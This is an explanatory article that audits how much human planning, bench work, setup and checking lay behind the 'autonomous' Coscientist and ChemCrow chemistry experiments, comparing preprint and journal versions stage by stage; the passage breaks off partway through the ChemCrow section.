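# How much of the work humans did in "autonomous" AI chemistry experiments

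## Human and machine work in a chemistry experiment

In an autonomous chemistry experiment, software chooses what to do next and machines do some or all of the physical work. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, date the first published machine that optimised a reaction by itself to 1988. A robotic arm moved the materials, a light-absorbance instrument followed the reactions, and the program adjusted quantities and times to raise the yield. In 2023, Coscientist and ChemCrow became the first well-known systems to plan laboratory chemistry with a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, like the ones behind ChatGPT. Their developers, and those of several later systems, have described the results as autonomous or nearly so.

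The word "autonomous" leaves open how much people still did, partly because, as Fox and Martens (2026) note in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, people frequently conflate "automation" with "autonomy". A robot that fills 96 wells from a list is automated, but it becomes autonomous, to some degree, only when something other than a person writes the list.

### The equipment

In this literature, an agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web, running code or sending a command to a robot, then reads the result and chooses again. Ramos, Collison and White (2024), in *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, describe agents as language models with tools for interacting with their surroundings. The model's output is still text, so to carry out a physical step, another program has to convert that text into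 machine movements, or a person has to read it and do the step by hand.

A liquid handler is a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between wells or vials. It usually has a pipette on a moving frame above a deck, which holds plastic plates with 24, 96 or more small wells and racks of disposable tips. The OT-2, a low-cost model from the company Opentrons, is common in academic work. A basic liquid handler does not weigh powders, unscrew bottles or fetch a plate from the freezer.

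A cloud laboratory is a remote facility, with its own staff and software, that runs experiments its customers send as code. Tobias and Wahab describe these laboratories as highly but not entirely automated. Technicians do the tasks that are too difficult or not worth the effort to automate, working as much like robots as they can. Customers have difficulty inspecting exactly how the facility handled their samples, so they may not know whether a robot or a technician carried a plate. When Carnegie Mellon University was planning its own cloud laboratory in 2022, The Guardian reported that it would have no scientists on site, but that half a dozen technicians would help it run 24 hours a day.

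A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory in which software uses each result to choose the next experiment. In most published cases, this software is a statistical optimiser rather than a language model. Engineers call the process a closed loop if the cycle of design, execution, measurement and redesign continues without human intervention. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Building Labs* that existing self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures their builders prepared them for, and that a new kind of experiment typically needs specialists to integrate hardware and write software. Language-model agents reduce the amount of task-specific software needed. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), they must also be more reliable than models that only produce text, because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create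 a hazard.

### One reaction from goal to checked product

Even an ordinary experiment without an AI agent involves many tasks that could be divided between humans and machines. *Rapid planning and analysis of high-throughput experiment arrays for reaction discovery* (Mahjour, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a small screen at the University of Michigan. The chemists wanted to make an ester from an amine and a carboxylic acid, which normally combine to give an amide. They picked three metal catalysts and four ligands (molecules that bind to the metal and change how it behaves), and planned to try each combination with and without the additive silver nitrate. That made 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 mixtures, one for each well of a small plate. They also chose acetonitrile as the solvent, a temperature of 60 °C and a reaction time of 18 hours.

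For the bench work that follows, someone has to buy or make each chemical, weigh it and dissolve it to a known concentration. In this case, someone first had to convert the amine into a more reactive salt. Plans often change at this point, and Mahjour and colleagues built their software to accept last-minute changes when a chemical dissolves poorly, decomposes or needs mixing with another before dosing.

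Dosing 24 wells by hand is quite feasible. If a liquid handler does it, a person or software must write the robot's code, and a person must put the plates, tips and solutions on the deck. The robot also needs calibration. Opentrons' *Robot calibration* requires a tip-length measurement the first time a given pipette uses a given type of tip, and Opentrons' *Labware Offsets* recommends checking the pipette's position against the plates before every run. On the company's newer Flex robot, according to Opentrons' *Protocol setup*, the start button stays inactive while any plate lacks position data. Organic solvents add more work because laboratories have traditionally used the OT-2 for water-based biological samples. In *Streamlining the automated discovery of porous organic cages*, the researchers changed the pipetting and travel speeds, pre-wetted the tips and lowered the maximum volumes,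 partly to stop solvent dripping into the wrong wells.

Fox and Martens mention clogs, precipitates and contamination as problems that arise during a run. Experienced technicians handle these routinely, but automated platforms often do not. Someone must notice the fault, decide whether the plate is still usable, and clear any blockage.

After 18 hours the Michigan chemists added a known amount of caffeine to every well as an internal standard, against which they could measure the product. They moved a little of each mixture to a fresh plate, diluted it and analyzed it by liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry (LC-MS). Chromatography separates a mixture by sending it through a column, which different substances leave at different times. The mass spectrometer then measures the masses of the charged molecules or fragments that each substance produces. The resulting trace, called a chromatogram,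 has a peak for each substance, and the area of the peak grows with the amount of that substance. In the gas version, GC-MS, a gas carries the sample through the column. CIRES's *Gas Chromatography-Mass Spectroscopy* is a short introduction to GC-MS.

Commercial software measured the peaks in the 24 traces. The best well, with copper iodide, pyridine and silver nitrate, had a yield of 18.5%. That would be poor for a known reaction, but this one was new, so the chemists judged it promising and took those conditions forward.

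Reading the trace takes judgement too. In *Factors to Consider for Synthesis in 1536-Well Plates*, Stevens, Palmer and colleagues (2025) ran amide couplings in which one reagent always left its own peak, so a product peak of 50–60% of the total area typically meant that the starting material had reacted completely. A program that treated this percentage as the extent of the reaction would report it as only about half complete.

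Identifying a product is a separate task from measuring its amount. Koelmel, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *An actionable annotation scoring framework for gas chromatography-high-resolution mass spectrometry*, warn that many compounds, even ones with different formulas, give similar GC-MS spectra when the intact molecule leaves no signal. The usual remedy is to measure an authentic sample of the expected product in the same way. *Transformation-Aware Molecular Networking for Interpretation of Untargeted LC–HRMS Data* calls a compound "confirmed" only if it matches such a standard in mass, fragments and time taken to leave the column under identical conditions. It treats a structure as tentative where the data cannot distinguish two isomers (molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement). In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, by Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), an agent assigned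 a peak to the expected dye and three organic chemists judged the assignment consistent, but the substance's identity was settled only when a synthesised sample of the dye gave the same signals.

### Five stages, and two kinds of work in each

Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation*, use the word "care" for the work people do around laboratory robots, from scheduling and restocking to cleaning up. Some of these tasks are very small, such as noticing that a machine cannot handle 200 microlitres at once and splitting the portion into two of 100. Ochiai and colleagues divide care into planning and operation. A finer division into five stages is more useful for comparing claims of autonomy, because a system can do one stage well and the next not at all.

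| Stage | Typical decision steps | Typical physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Which reaction, reagents, temperature and time; how to express the plan as robot code | None |
| Reagent preparation | Which grade and concentration; what to do when a solid will not dissolve | Weighing, dissolving, filling the stock plate |
| Instrument setup | Which tips and plates, where they sit, how fast to pipette | Loading, calibrating, carrying plates between machines |
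| Error recovery | Whether to stop, repeat or carry on after a fault | Clearing a clog, replacing a tip, remaking a solution |
| Result checking | Which peak is the product; whether the yield is good enough; whether to compare with an authentic sample | Taking and diluting samples, loading the chromatograph |

Dosing and heating have no separate row because they involve no human work when a machine does them. Dosing by hand counts as reagent preparation.

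A decision step is a point where someone or something chooses what to do. A manual step is physical work done by a person. Humans can make the decisions without doing the manual work, or the reverse, and either experiment could be published as "autonomous". For example, an agent could choose every condition in the Michigan screen while a student pipettes all 24 wells from its instructions. Or a chemist could fix every condition beforehand, and a fully stocked robot line could dose, heat and measure the plate over a weekend with nobody in the building.

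Tobias and Wahab's list of notable self-driving laboratories includes a 2022 platform on which people dispensed the liquid reagents, loaded the vials and did the analysis by hand, while a machine-learning model predicted yields. They prefer to rate "software autonomy" and "hardware autonomy" separately. Several numbered scales of autonomy exist, and only some of them rate the two separately.

### Before, during and after the run

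Timing matters as much as the kind of work. Setup is the work people finish before the run starts, including stocking reagents, calibrating instruments and writing software connections. It covers more than the instrument-setup stage. Dissolving a catalyst the day before, for example, counts as setup even though it belongs to the reagent-preparation stage. An intervention is human work or advice that enters after the run has started. In *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning*, a study of protein mixtures, the researchers preloaded stock solutions and calibrated the robot, which is setup. Their software then tracked the volume in each stock well and prompted a refill to 1,800 microlitres whenever it fell below 200. Refilling a well during the run is an intervention, even though the same task before the run is setup. Checks that a chemist makes after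 the run can still change the conclusions drawn from it.

Unassisted execution means completing an experiment from goal to checked product with no human decision steps, manual steps or interventions. A claim of unassisted execution needs to state where the experiment starts. A great many robot runs come close to qualifying if the experiment starts once the solutions are on the robot's deck, but very few would if it starts with an empty deck and a list of suppliers.

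An approval gate is a point where the system must wait for a person's permission. Some systems require approval more often than others. In the system of Liu and colleagues, an expert approves the limits of a whole campaign once and switches on the agent's access, after which the agent can submit measurements without further approval. The software refused a request that the agent made before the researcher had enabled its access. Some 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher intervened by asking for a measurement of every well and raising the limit from 20 injections to 30. The agent could still choose the order of the wells and which measurements to repeat, but it could no longer skip wells.

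An approval step takes little human work if the chemist approves every plan. It can still matter a good deal, because a chemist who would have stopped a bad plan is a safeguard that an unattended system lacks. How much the step mattered depends on which plans the chemist rejected, so the number of approved plans alone is not very informative.

### The supplied menu

Most agents choose from a menu, a closed set of reagents, instruments and commands that people have prepared. For optimisation experiments, Tobias and Wahab likewise distinguish the search space (all the experiments allowed) from the selection of experiments within it. In most of the self-driving laboratories they rate, a human sets the search space and a computer selects the experiments.

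The menu limits what the agent can get wrong. An agent given the Michigan menu could choose a useless ligand, but it could not order the wrong isomer, make up a solution at ten times the intended strength or use a hazardous reagent that nobody had stocked. The menu also limits how much a success proves. A program that tries *n* options in random order finds the best one after (*n* + 1)/2 tries on average, which is 12.5 for 24 wells. For their own plate of 28 wells, Liu and colleagues report a random-order baseline of 14.5 measurements, compared with about seven for their agent in a replay of stored data. The agent halved the number of measurements, but the best well was already on the plate, and a random search would also have found it.

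The menu of reagents and commands that people give an agent can also introduce errors. When Stevens and colleagues used their amines as trifluoroacetate salts, 74% of 696 tiny reactions gave none of the desired product. When they used the same amines in their free form, the product peaks covered more than half the trace in 63% of the reactions. In a smaller test, the salts reached full conversion when the robot was told to mix the liquid at every addition, and in stirred vials the salt form made no difference. An agent given only the salts and no mixing command would get mostly failed reactions. It could reasonably conclude that the chemistry does not work, but the error would come from the options people had given it.

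### A table for comparing experiments

One row per stage is enough to record who did what. Suppose that an agent receives the Michigan menu, chooses eight of the 24 mixtures and writes the robot code, while a chemist does the bench work and later checks the best product against an authentic sample. Suppose also that the published account does not mention faults. The entries would be these:

| Stage | Who decided | Who did the physical work | When people worked |
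|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Person set the goal and menu; agent chose the mixtures and wrote the code | None needed | Before |
| Reagent preparation | Person | Person | Before |
| Instrument setup | Person | Person loaded and calibrated the robot and carried the plate to the heater | Before and during |
| Error recovery | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Result checking | Agent picked the best well; person confirmed the product | Robot diluted the samples; person loaded the chromatograph | During and after |

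The entry "nobody" requires a statement or a log showing that no person took part. If human involvement is not mentioned, the entry is "not reported", because an omission is weaker evidence. This is especially true for faults and refills, which chemists deal with so routinely that they may not think to write them down.

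## Human work in the Coscientist experiments

Coscientist runs on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Four weeks later, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), a preprint from Carnegie Mellon University, described a first version. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) gave a longer account in the journal Nature that December, with an employee of the company Emerald Cloud Lab as a fourth author. The two papers disclose different things about the human work, so a reader needs both.

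Coscientist's central component is a GPT-4 instance called the Planner. It takes a request in plain English and has commands to search the web, run Python code, consult an instrument's documentation, and run an experiment. The experiment command either sends code to an instrument or prints a procedure for a person to follow by hand. People also wrote the standing instructions that the Planner receives before any request. In the preprint version, they instructed the model to reason about its actions, search the internet, calculate all the quantities and then perform the reaction.

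Only some of the tasks in the Nature paper involved a laboratory. A robot drew coloured patterns on plates, and the agent had to work out which wells held which colours. The agent also ran two palladium-catalysed reactions and sent a caffeine sample through a chromatograph at Emerald. In the other tasks it wrote synthesis procedures, searched documentation and compound libraries, or picked reaction conditions from published tables of results.

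### The two palladium couplings

The Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions both use palladium to join two carbon fragments. One fragment comes from an aryl halide, a ring-shaped molecule with a halogen atom attached, such as bromobenzene. The Suzuki reaction joins this fragment to a boronic acid, and the Sonogashira reaction joins it to an alkyne. Chemists have known both reactions since the 1970s.

Boiko and colleagues gave the agent an OT-2 robot with two plates on its deck. The source plate held stock solutions of phenylboronic acid, phenylacetylene (the alkyne), several aryl halides, two catalysts and two bases, along with the solvent. The target plate sat on a heater-shaker module. The agent searched the web for the proportions and conditions of each reaction, and about half of the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia. It then chose reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's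 code. The design took less than four minutes, according to Stoughton's article for the US National Science Foundation, *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*.

In the run the preprint describes, the agent chose bromobenzene for the Suzuki reaction and iodobenzene for the Sonogashira reaction, with triethylamine as the base. In other runs it chose *p*-nitroiodobenzene because it reacts readily, or bromobenzene because it is less toxic than the iodides. It never mistakenly chose phenylboronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction.

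The agent had few reagents to choose from. The preprint names three aryl halides, so there were at least 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways to pick one halide, one coupling partner, one catalyst and one base. For either reaction, half of these combinations contain the wrong partner, and the other 12 all contain the types of reagent that the reaction needs. Among the reagents, the agent could therefore go badly wrong only in choosing between phenylboronic acid and phenylacetylene, which anyone could look up in an encyclopedia. There was more room for error in the amounts and the heating conditions, since a tenfold error in a volume could have spoiled the result. Boiko and colleagues acknowledge that their equipment limited the range of compounds. To compensate, they tested the agent on large compound libraries for five common types of reaction, but only on a computer.

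To fill the source plate, someone had to choose compounds that dissolve, set their concentrations, decide which well held what, and weigh and dissolve the compounds. In the preprint's acknowledgements, Boiko and colleagues thank four Carnegie Mellon chemistry groups for chemicals, and a fifth, led by Kevin Noonan, for chemicals and access to a GC-MS instrument. Neither version's main text identifies who did the weighing and dissolving. A person almost certainly did it, because the solutions were ready before the agent started and an OT-2 cannot weigh powders.

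### The heater-shaker error

The agent's first protocol used the wrong name for a heater-shaker command. The researchers had asked the agent to use the heater-shaker module to make the task harder, since Opentrons released it after GPT-4's training data ended. The agent looked up the documentation and corrected its code, which then ran. Stoughton reports that no human prompted the agent to do this.

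This was real error recovery, but it was easy to automate because failed code produces an error message, which Coscientist automatically passes back to the Planner. A basic liquid handler sends no error message when a droplet hangs from a tip or a reagent has come out of solution. Neither main text reports whether such faults occurred or who dealt with them.

The correction also relied on work people had done beforehand. According to the preprint, Boiko and colleagues had converted all 14 sections of the OT-2's programming documentation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for texts with similar meanings. When the Planner sent a query, the program converted it the same way and returned the closest sections. The researchers describe this search as critical for giving the agent information about the heater-shaker. Without it, the agent would have had to guess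 the command's name or find it on the web.

### Checking the products

Stoughton reports that Boiko analysed the finished samples. For the Suzuki reaction, the GC-MS trace had a signal at 9.53 minutes whose spectrum matched biphenyl, the expected product. For the Sonogashira reaction, a signal at 12.92 minutes had the expected product's molecular mass and a very similar fragment pattern. The preprint's appendix shows traces of the two reaction mixtures. In Nature, Boiko and colleagues added measurements of the pure standards, which makes the identification much stronger. The spectra also included a signal from the intact molecules, which reduces the risk of a false match.

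The main text gives no yields for the two reactions, so the evidence shows that some product formed but not how well the conditions worked. The Suzuki result is also ambiguous, because biphenyl can also form in a familiar side reaction, when two molecules of phenylboronic acid join in the presence of palladium. A control well without the aryl halide would show how much of the signal came from this side reaction, but no such control appears in the main text. The Sonogashira result does not have this problem, because two joined molecules of phenylacetylene are heavier than the expected product.

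The paper describes no role for the agent in the chemical analysis. A person chose the instrument, decided which peak was the product and compared the results with the standards. The main text does not say who took samples from the plate or loaded the chromatograph, and it refers readers to the Supplementary Information for details of the analysis.

### "No human decision-making"

Boiko and colleagues write in Nature that their setup was not yet fully automated, because people moved the plates, but that "no human decision-making was involved". The matching passage in the preprint doesn't mention the plates or human decisions.

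If the sentence covers only the time between the request and the end of the robot's protocol, the evidence for it is fairly good. The agent picked the reagents and amounts and wrote and repaired the code, and a person carrying a plate between machines has little to decide. Some doubt remains because, in the preprint's list of contributions, Boiko and colleagues state that Boiko "assisted and oversaw" the experiments. Assisting may mean only moving plates. Overseeing at least put a chemist in a position to stop a bad protocol, although neither main text describes an approval step. The preprint prints the full exchange of messages for the colour task but not for the couplings. For those it has only a figure of the agent's steps and the generated code, which is not enough to check whether anyone gave advice along the way.

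The sentence is wrong as a description of the whole experiment. People chose the two reactions, the reagents on the plate, the heater-shaker and the method of analysis, and a person judged the outcome. People may also have chosen which of the agent's plans to carry out. The plans differed between runs, and the Nature paper compares the reagent choices across several runs. Its main text does not state how many of these plans the robot executed or how many attempts failed. The claim is considerably stronger if the robot ran the first plan than if a chemist picked a sensible one from several, because that choice would have had a large effect on the result.

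| Stage | Who decided | Who did the physical work | When people worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | People set the reactions, the menu and the use of the heater-shaker; agent chose reagents, amounts and conditions and wrote the code | None needed | Before |
| Reagent preparation | People | People, whom neither main text names | Before |
| Instrument setup | People chose the equipment | People moved the plates; neither main text says who loaded and calibrated the robot | Before and during |
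| Error recovery | Agent corrected one error in its code; neither main text mentions physical faults | Not stated in either main text | Not stated in either main text |
| Result checking | Boiko identified the products | Not stated in either main text | After |

### The colour tasks

Before the couplings, the researchers gave the agent simpler tasks on the liquid handler. It wrote code to draw a red cross, a blue diagonal and a yellow rectangle, and to colour every other row of a plate. In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues write that such requests led to "mostly accurate" protocols. In the Nature version, they call the protocols accurate and do not explain the change. They might have repeated the task with a better version of the system, or just edited the sentence.

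A harder task required two instruments. The plate had a red, a yellow and a blue solution in three wells, and the agent had to find out which was where. In Nature, Boiko and colleagues describe this as a toy task that the system had to solve without any prior information. But the request printed in the preprint's appendix names the three colours and the three wells, so a random guess would be right one time in six. The request also contained a description of the equipment, but the appendix has a placeholder in its place, so it is impossible to judge from the log how much help the agent had with the robot.

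The agent's code moved 10 microlitres from each well to a fresh plate and diluted each sample with 290 microlitres of water. The agent then requested a measurement of how strongly the samples absorbed light of different wavelengths. The reply gave the data file's name and the shape of its array: 8 rows, 12 columns and 41 wavelengths, from 350 to 750 nanometres in steps of 10. It ended with the advice "Think about how would different colors absorb first."

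As the message suggested, the agent wrote down which colours of light red, yellow and blue substances absorb, then wrote code to find the wavelength of greatest absorbance in each well. The results were 530, 430 and 630 nanometres, from which it correctly identified the solutions as red, yellow and blue.

The details of the file are ordinary setup, like those in an instrument's manual. The advice gave more help because it told the agent which principle to think about, and that was most of the science in the task, even though the advice did not state how the principle links absorbance to colour. The preprint includes the advice in its appendix but not in its main text. In Nature, the researchers state that the agent needed a guiding prompt. "Needed" suggests that the agent had failed without it at least once, but the main text does not give the number of attempts.

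The timing of the advice is less clear. The preprint's appendices label a human scientist's messages as prompts and other modules' output as user messages, and this message is labelled as a user message. The researchers may have written the advice into the measurement command's automatic reply before the run started, in which case it was setup. If someone typed it after the measurement, it was an intervention. Either way, a person who knew the answer, and had perhaps seen the agent miss it, supplied the idea.

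Neither main text says who carried the plate to the instrument that measured absorbance. Stoughton seems to say this task was done at Emerald, but the code in the preprint's log is for an Opentrons robot.

### The caffeine run at Emerald Cloud Lab

Emerald's customers write their experiments in the company's programming language, Symbolic Lab Language. The language was unfamiliar to GPT-4, so Boiko and colleagues supplied a guide to its functions. When given a simple request, the system chose the appropriate function, a separate GPT-4 model summarized the function's documentation, and the Planner used the summary to write code. According to the paper's main text, the researchers had the code run once, on a caffeine standard, using high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), in which a pump pushes liquid through a column under high pressure.

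The agent decided little in this run. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentHPLC*, the basic form of the command needs only the sample names and generates a protocol from them. Emerald's software selected the column, the liquids that carried the sample through it, and the gradient (how the mixture of those liquids changes during the run). In a new separation, these choices take most of an analytical chemist's effort. Boiko and colleagues note that improving the result would require further experiments in which the agent used web search to specify such settings.

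The trace also showed that an air bubble had entered the instrument along with the sample. Boiko and colleagues took this as a sign that cloud laboratories need automated quality control. Their main text does not describe the agent looking at the trace, or a repeat of the run.

Gusev, Kline and colleagues (2025) later examined the problem using Emerald's records, in *Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory*. Ben Kline is also the Emerald author of the Coscientist paper. A bubble can shift, distort or remove a peak, and recognising the cause usually takes an expert. In an ordinary laboratory, a scientist often watches the instrument for such faults, but this is impractical at a facility that runs many instruments at once. If a fault goes unnoticed, a program that chooses experiments based on earlier results could run several rounds in response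 to a false signal.

Gusev and colleagues trained a model to recognise bubbles from the pressure in the instrument, using about 25,000 runs and three rounds of labelling by a human expert. On 967 new runs, it agreed with the expert 96% of the time. Emerald now uses the model to attach a probability of contamination to each run. The researchers had expected bubbles in about 1% of runs and found more. Most had no appreciable effect on the results, judging by the facility's routine instrument tests. The bubbles were mainly air in the solvent lines, so the model might not have caught one that came in with the sample, as the one in the caffeine run did.

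### What the facility's staff do

Emerald Cloud Lab's customers design the experiments and ship in their samples, and the company runs the experiments, according to its *See How It Works*. In *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*, Arias and Taylor describe moving DNA research from a Carnegie Mellon engineering laboratory to Emerald. They call the facility's approach hybrid automation: software translates the customer's commands into instructions and manages the queue, and human operators work with the instruments to complete the protocol. Operators are needed because some tasks have no automated equipment and some machines cannot work together directly.

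A Guardian reporter who toured the facility by remote-controlled robot in 2022 saw no scientists, only a few staff following instructions on screens attached to their trolleys. The staff loaded reagents and samples into the instruments and handled the few instruments that nobody could automate. They also lifted the largest liquid containers and unwrapped samples that came by mail, which robots could not do. Most of them had worked for Amazon. Emerald had started with scientists and laboratory technicians, but found that the job gave them too little to do.

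These accounts suggest that the operators provide labour but make very few scientific decisions. Their work can still change a result. Arias and Taylor lost valuable samples because of software faults and mishandling by operators. Often neither Arias and Taylor nor Emerald's internal teams could diagnose a problem, so the only option was to repeat the experiment in the hope of learning whether the cause was scientific, mechanical or human. A language model that received only the final data would have even less information to work with.

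Other staff look after the instruments between experiments. Gusev and colleagues report that Emerald tests each instrument weekly or monthly with known substances, and that a human expert confirms whether it passed. These tests can miss faults. The bubble model's output revealed that one of eight instruments had faulty valves, and the instrument returned to normal after a repair.

The experiment may also have needed approval. Cloud laboratories told The Guardian that they review all scheduled experiments and can reject any that appear illegal or dangerous. A caffeine standard would be unlikely to cause concern, and the Nature paper's main text does not mention a review or describe what the operators did for this run. Based on the facility's normal practice, they probably loaded the sample and the solvents.

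| Stage | Colour identification | Caffeine run |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | People named the colours and wells and described the equipment; agent chose the dilution and wrote the code | People made the request and supplied the documentation; agent chose the function and wrote the code; Emerald's software chose the column, liquids and gradient |
| Reagent preparation | Neither main text says who prepared the three solutions | Main text does not say who prepared the standard |
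| Instrument setup | Neither main text says who loaded the robot or carried the plate | Probably Emerald's operators, before the run |
| Error recovery | People added advice about absorbance | Main text describes no response to the bubble |
| Result checking | Agent interpreted the measurements; people judged the answer correct | People recognised the bubble in the trace |

### Yield optimisation without a laboratory

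The Nature paper also reports what its authors call optimisation experiments, in which the agent searched for the conditions that give a reaction its highest yield. No reactions took place in these experiments, because Boiko and colleagues used two datasets of yields that other chemists had already measured for every combination of conditions. One covered Suzuki reactions and the other Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, which use palladium to join carbon to nitrogen. When the agent named a combination, a program looked up its yield in the dataset.

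The agent had up to 20 turns per game, which the researchers give as 5.2% of the Suzuki space and 6.9% of the Buchwald–Hartwig space. The two spaces therefore contained roughly 385 and 290 combinations. On each turn the agent had to comment on the last result, choose new conditions and explain the choice. Boiko and colleagues scored a turn by its normalised advantage:

(yield − average yield) ÷ (highest yield − average yield)

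The score is 1 for the best combination and 0 for an average one. For example, if the average yield were 40% and the highest 90%, a combination yielding 65% would score 0.5. The researchers also tracked the highest score so far, which they call the normalised maximum advantage.

GPT-4's scores on individual turns rose during the game, which suggests that it used the earlier results. This is better evidence than the rise in its highest score so far, which can never fall and would also tend to rise with random choices. The best of 20 random picks lies on average at about the 95th percentile of all the combinations. On the Suzuki data, GPT-4 did better on both measures than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment. Boiko and colleagues caution that the difference in turn-by-turn scores may reflect how much each method explores unfamiliar conditions.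 A method can deliberately try unpromising conditions to learn more about the full set of combinations.

In some of the games, the researchers first showed GPT-4 the yields of ten random combinations. This improved its first guesses, but it reached about the same best score without them. The researchers could not determine whether GPT-4 had seen the datasets in training. They argue that its first guesses would have been better if it had, which is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model can learn which ligands generally work well without memorizing any particular yield.

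The game is a useful test of planning, and it covers many more combinations than the source plate in the couplings did. It does not test the other four stages of an experiment. The chemists who made the datasets had already prepared the reagents, run the equipment and checked the products. Every choice immediately produced a usable number, without physical problems such as bubbles.

### Changes in wording, and what outsiders could check

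In the preprint's conclusion, Boiko and colleagues describe a system capable of "autonomously designing, planning, and executing complex scientific experiments". In the equivalent sentence in Nature, they call the system a proof of concept and write "(semi-)autonomously" instead. They also changed "remarkably high" reasoning capabilities to "appreciable" ones. But "autonomous" remains in the title, and the Nature abstract describes Coscientist as a system that "autonomously designs, plans and performs complex experiments" one sentence before it uses "(semi-)autonomous". That term doesn't specify which experiments were only partly autonomous, but the methods indicate that all the physical ones were.

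Outsiders could check only part of this. In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues promised to release the data, code and prompts with later versions. In Nature, they cited safety concerns and postponed the full release until the United States develops regulations for AI and its scientific uses. They provided a simpler implementation but warned that it may not produce the same results. The missing prompts matter most for judging how much work humans did, because researchers can put advice in an agent's standing instructions as well as in messages during the run. In the colour task, a single sentence of advice made a difference.

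The journal's reviewers had access to Coscientist as a web application, and the researchers write that this allowed the reviewers to verify any statement about the work. The reviewers could have used it to test the planning and the code, but not to find out who filled the source plate, how many runs had failed or whether anyone had intervened at the bench.

The researchers also had close ties to the cloud laboratory. Kline and two colleagues at Emerald helped them process the company's documentation for the preprint. The agent used this documentation, so their help was part of the setup. Kline later became an author of the Nature paper, which Emerald Cloud Lab lists among its press items. Seven months before the preprint, The Guardian had reported that Emerald was to build Carnegie Mellon's own cloud laboratory. These ties do not make the caffeine result doubtful, and the researchers did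 report the air bubble, which reflected poorly on the facility.

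## Human work in the ChemCrow experiments

ChemCrow is another GPT-4 agent from 2023. Unlike Coscientist, it relies on specialised software for most of the chemical planning. Bran, Cox and colleagues described it in a 2023 preprint, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, and published a revised version under the same title in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2024. The six researchers came from EPFL (a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland), the University of Rochester and IBM Research, which owns the robot they used.

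Both versions report that a robot made four known compounds (an insect repellent and three catalysts), and the researchers describe these syntheses as autonomous. Both also report that ChemCrow suggested a new light-absorbing molecule, or chromophore, which somebody then made and measured. The researchers present the chromophore work as a collaboration between humans and AI.

### From request to launch

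Bran and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of tools with a description of each. The tools included web and literature search, a Python interpreter, safety checks and a connection to IBM's chemistry software. GPT-4 wrote down its reasoning before choosing each tool.

The user asked the agent to plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent, and the agent chose DEET. For one catalyst, the user asked for a thiourea organocatalyst that speeds up the Diels–Alder reaction. This request narrowed the choice to one family of organocatalysts, which are metal-free organic catalysts. The other two catalysts, Ricci's and Takemoto's, appear by name in the tasks that the researchers used to evaluate ChemCrow. If the robot runs began with those tasks, the agent chose the compound itself in only two of the four cases.

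The process then had five steps:

1. The agent converts the compound's name into SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text.
2. A planning tool sends the structure to IBM's RXN for Chemistry, where one model works backwards to suitable starting materials. Another model turns the reaction into machine-readable actions, with solvents and conditions.
3. An execution tool checks the actions against the rules of RoboRXN, IBM's robotic platform. If the platform returns an error such as "not enough solvent", a language model edits the procedure and tries again until the procedure is valid.
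4. The tool asks the user for permission to launch the synthesis.
5. If the user agrees, the tool launches the run and returns a success message.

GPT-4 therefore chose what to make and which tools to use, while IBM's models planned the synthesis. Planning was still highly automated, since no person had to choose the reactants, but the experiments are weak evidence about GPT-4's own knowledge of synthesis.

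The message in the last step means only that the run has started. Bran and colleagues describe no tool for reading a chromatogram or reporting whether a product formed. These runs were not closed loops, because the agent would have received the same success message if a reaction failed and would have had no reason to try different conditions.

The researchers do not report whether the user ever refused permission or asked for changes. Some safeguards are automatic. Before giving or running a synthesis, the software checks the compound against lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stops if it finds a match.

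### Four one-step reactions

Bran and colleagues give the procedure for each compound in their appendix. All four reactions join an amine to a highly reactive partner in a single step, without a metal catalyst. For DEET, the partner was an acid chloride, and the mixture needed an hour of stirring at 25 °C. The three catalysts were made from the same isothiocyanate, each with a different amine. One of these mixtures needed an hour at 60 °C, and the other two needed a day at 25 °C.

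These reactions are easy to plan. In the researchers' own evaluation, GPT-4 without tools outperformed ChemCrow on easy tasks such as the synthesis of DEET. They attribute this to memorisation.

The robot received many of its reagents already dissolved. The isothiocyanate was a 1-molar solution in THF, a common solvent, and the acid chloride was a 1-molar solution in dichloromethane. The amine for Ricci's catalyst was a solid, so the 223.8 milligrams needed went into the steel reactor in a glass ampoule, and the platform raised the pressure until the ampoule broke. Someone or something had to weigh the powder and fill the ampoule first. Bran and colleagues do not say who did this or who made the solutions, but it was almost certainly a person.

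They also do not say when the solutions were prepared. If the solutions were already in stock, they belonged to the supplied menu, and making them was setup. If IBM's staff prepared them after seeing the agent's plan, the work was an intervention between planning and launch. In the preprint, the researchers thank the RXN team for limited access to the platform "for the sole scope of executing the reported syntheses". With such access, staff could have prepared the materials for each compound separately.

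### What changed between the plan and the run

The supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024) contains a plan for making Takemoto's catalyst that can be compared with the procedure the robot carried out. The plan calls for mixing 0.3 millimoles of one reactant, 0.5 millimoles of the other and 0.2 ml of THF, stirring the mixture at 25 °C for 24 hours, and finally concentrating and purifying it.

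The reported procedure has the same temperature and time, but 14.7 ml of added THF and no concentration or purification. The reactant volumes match the plan too. (The procedure gives the amounts as 3 and 5 millimoles, but 0.3 and 0.5 ml of a 1-molar solution contain a tenth of that.)

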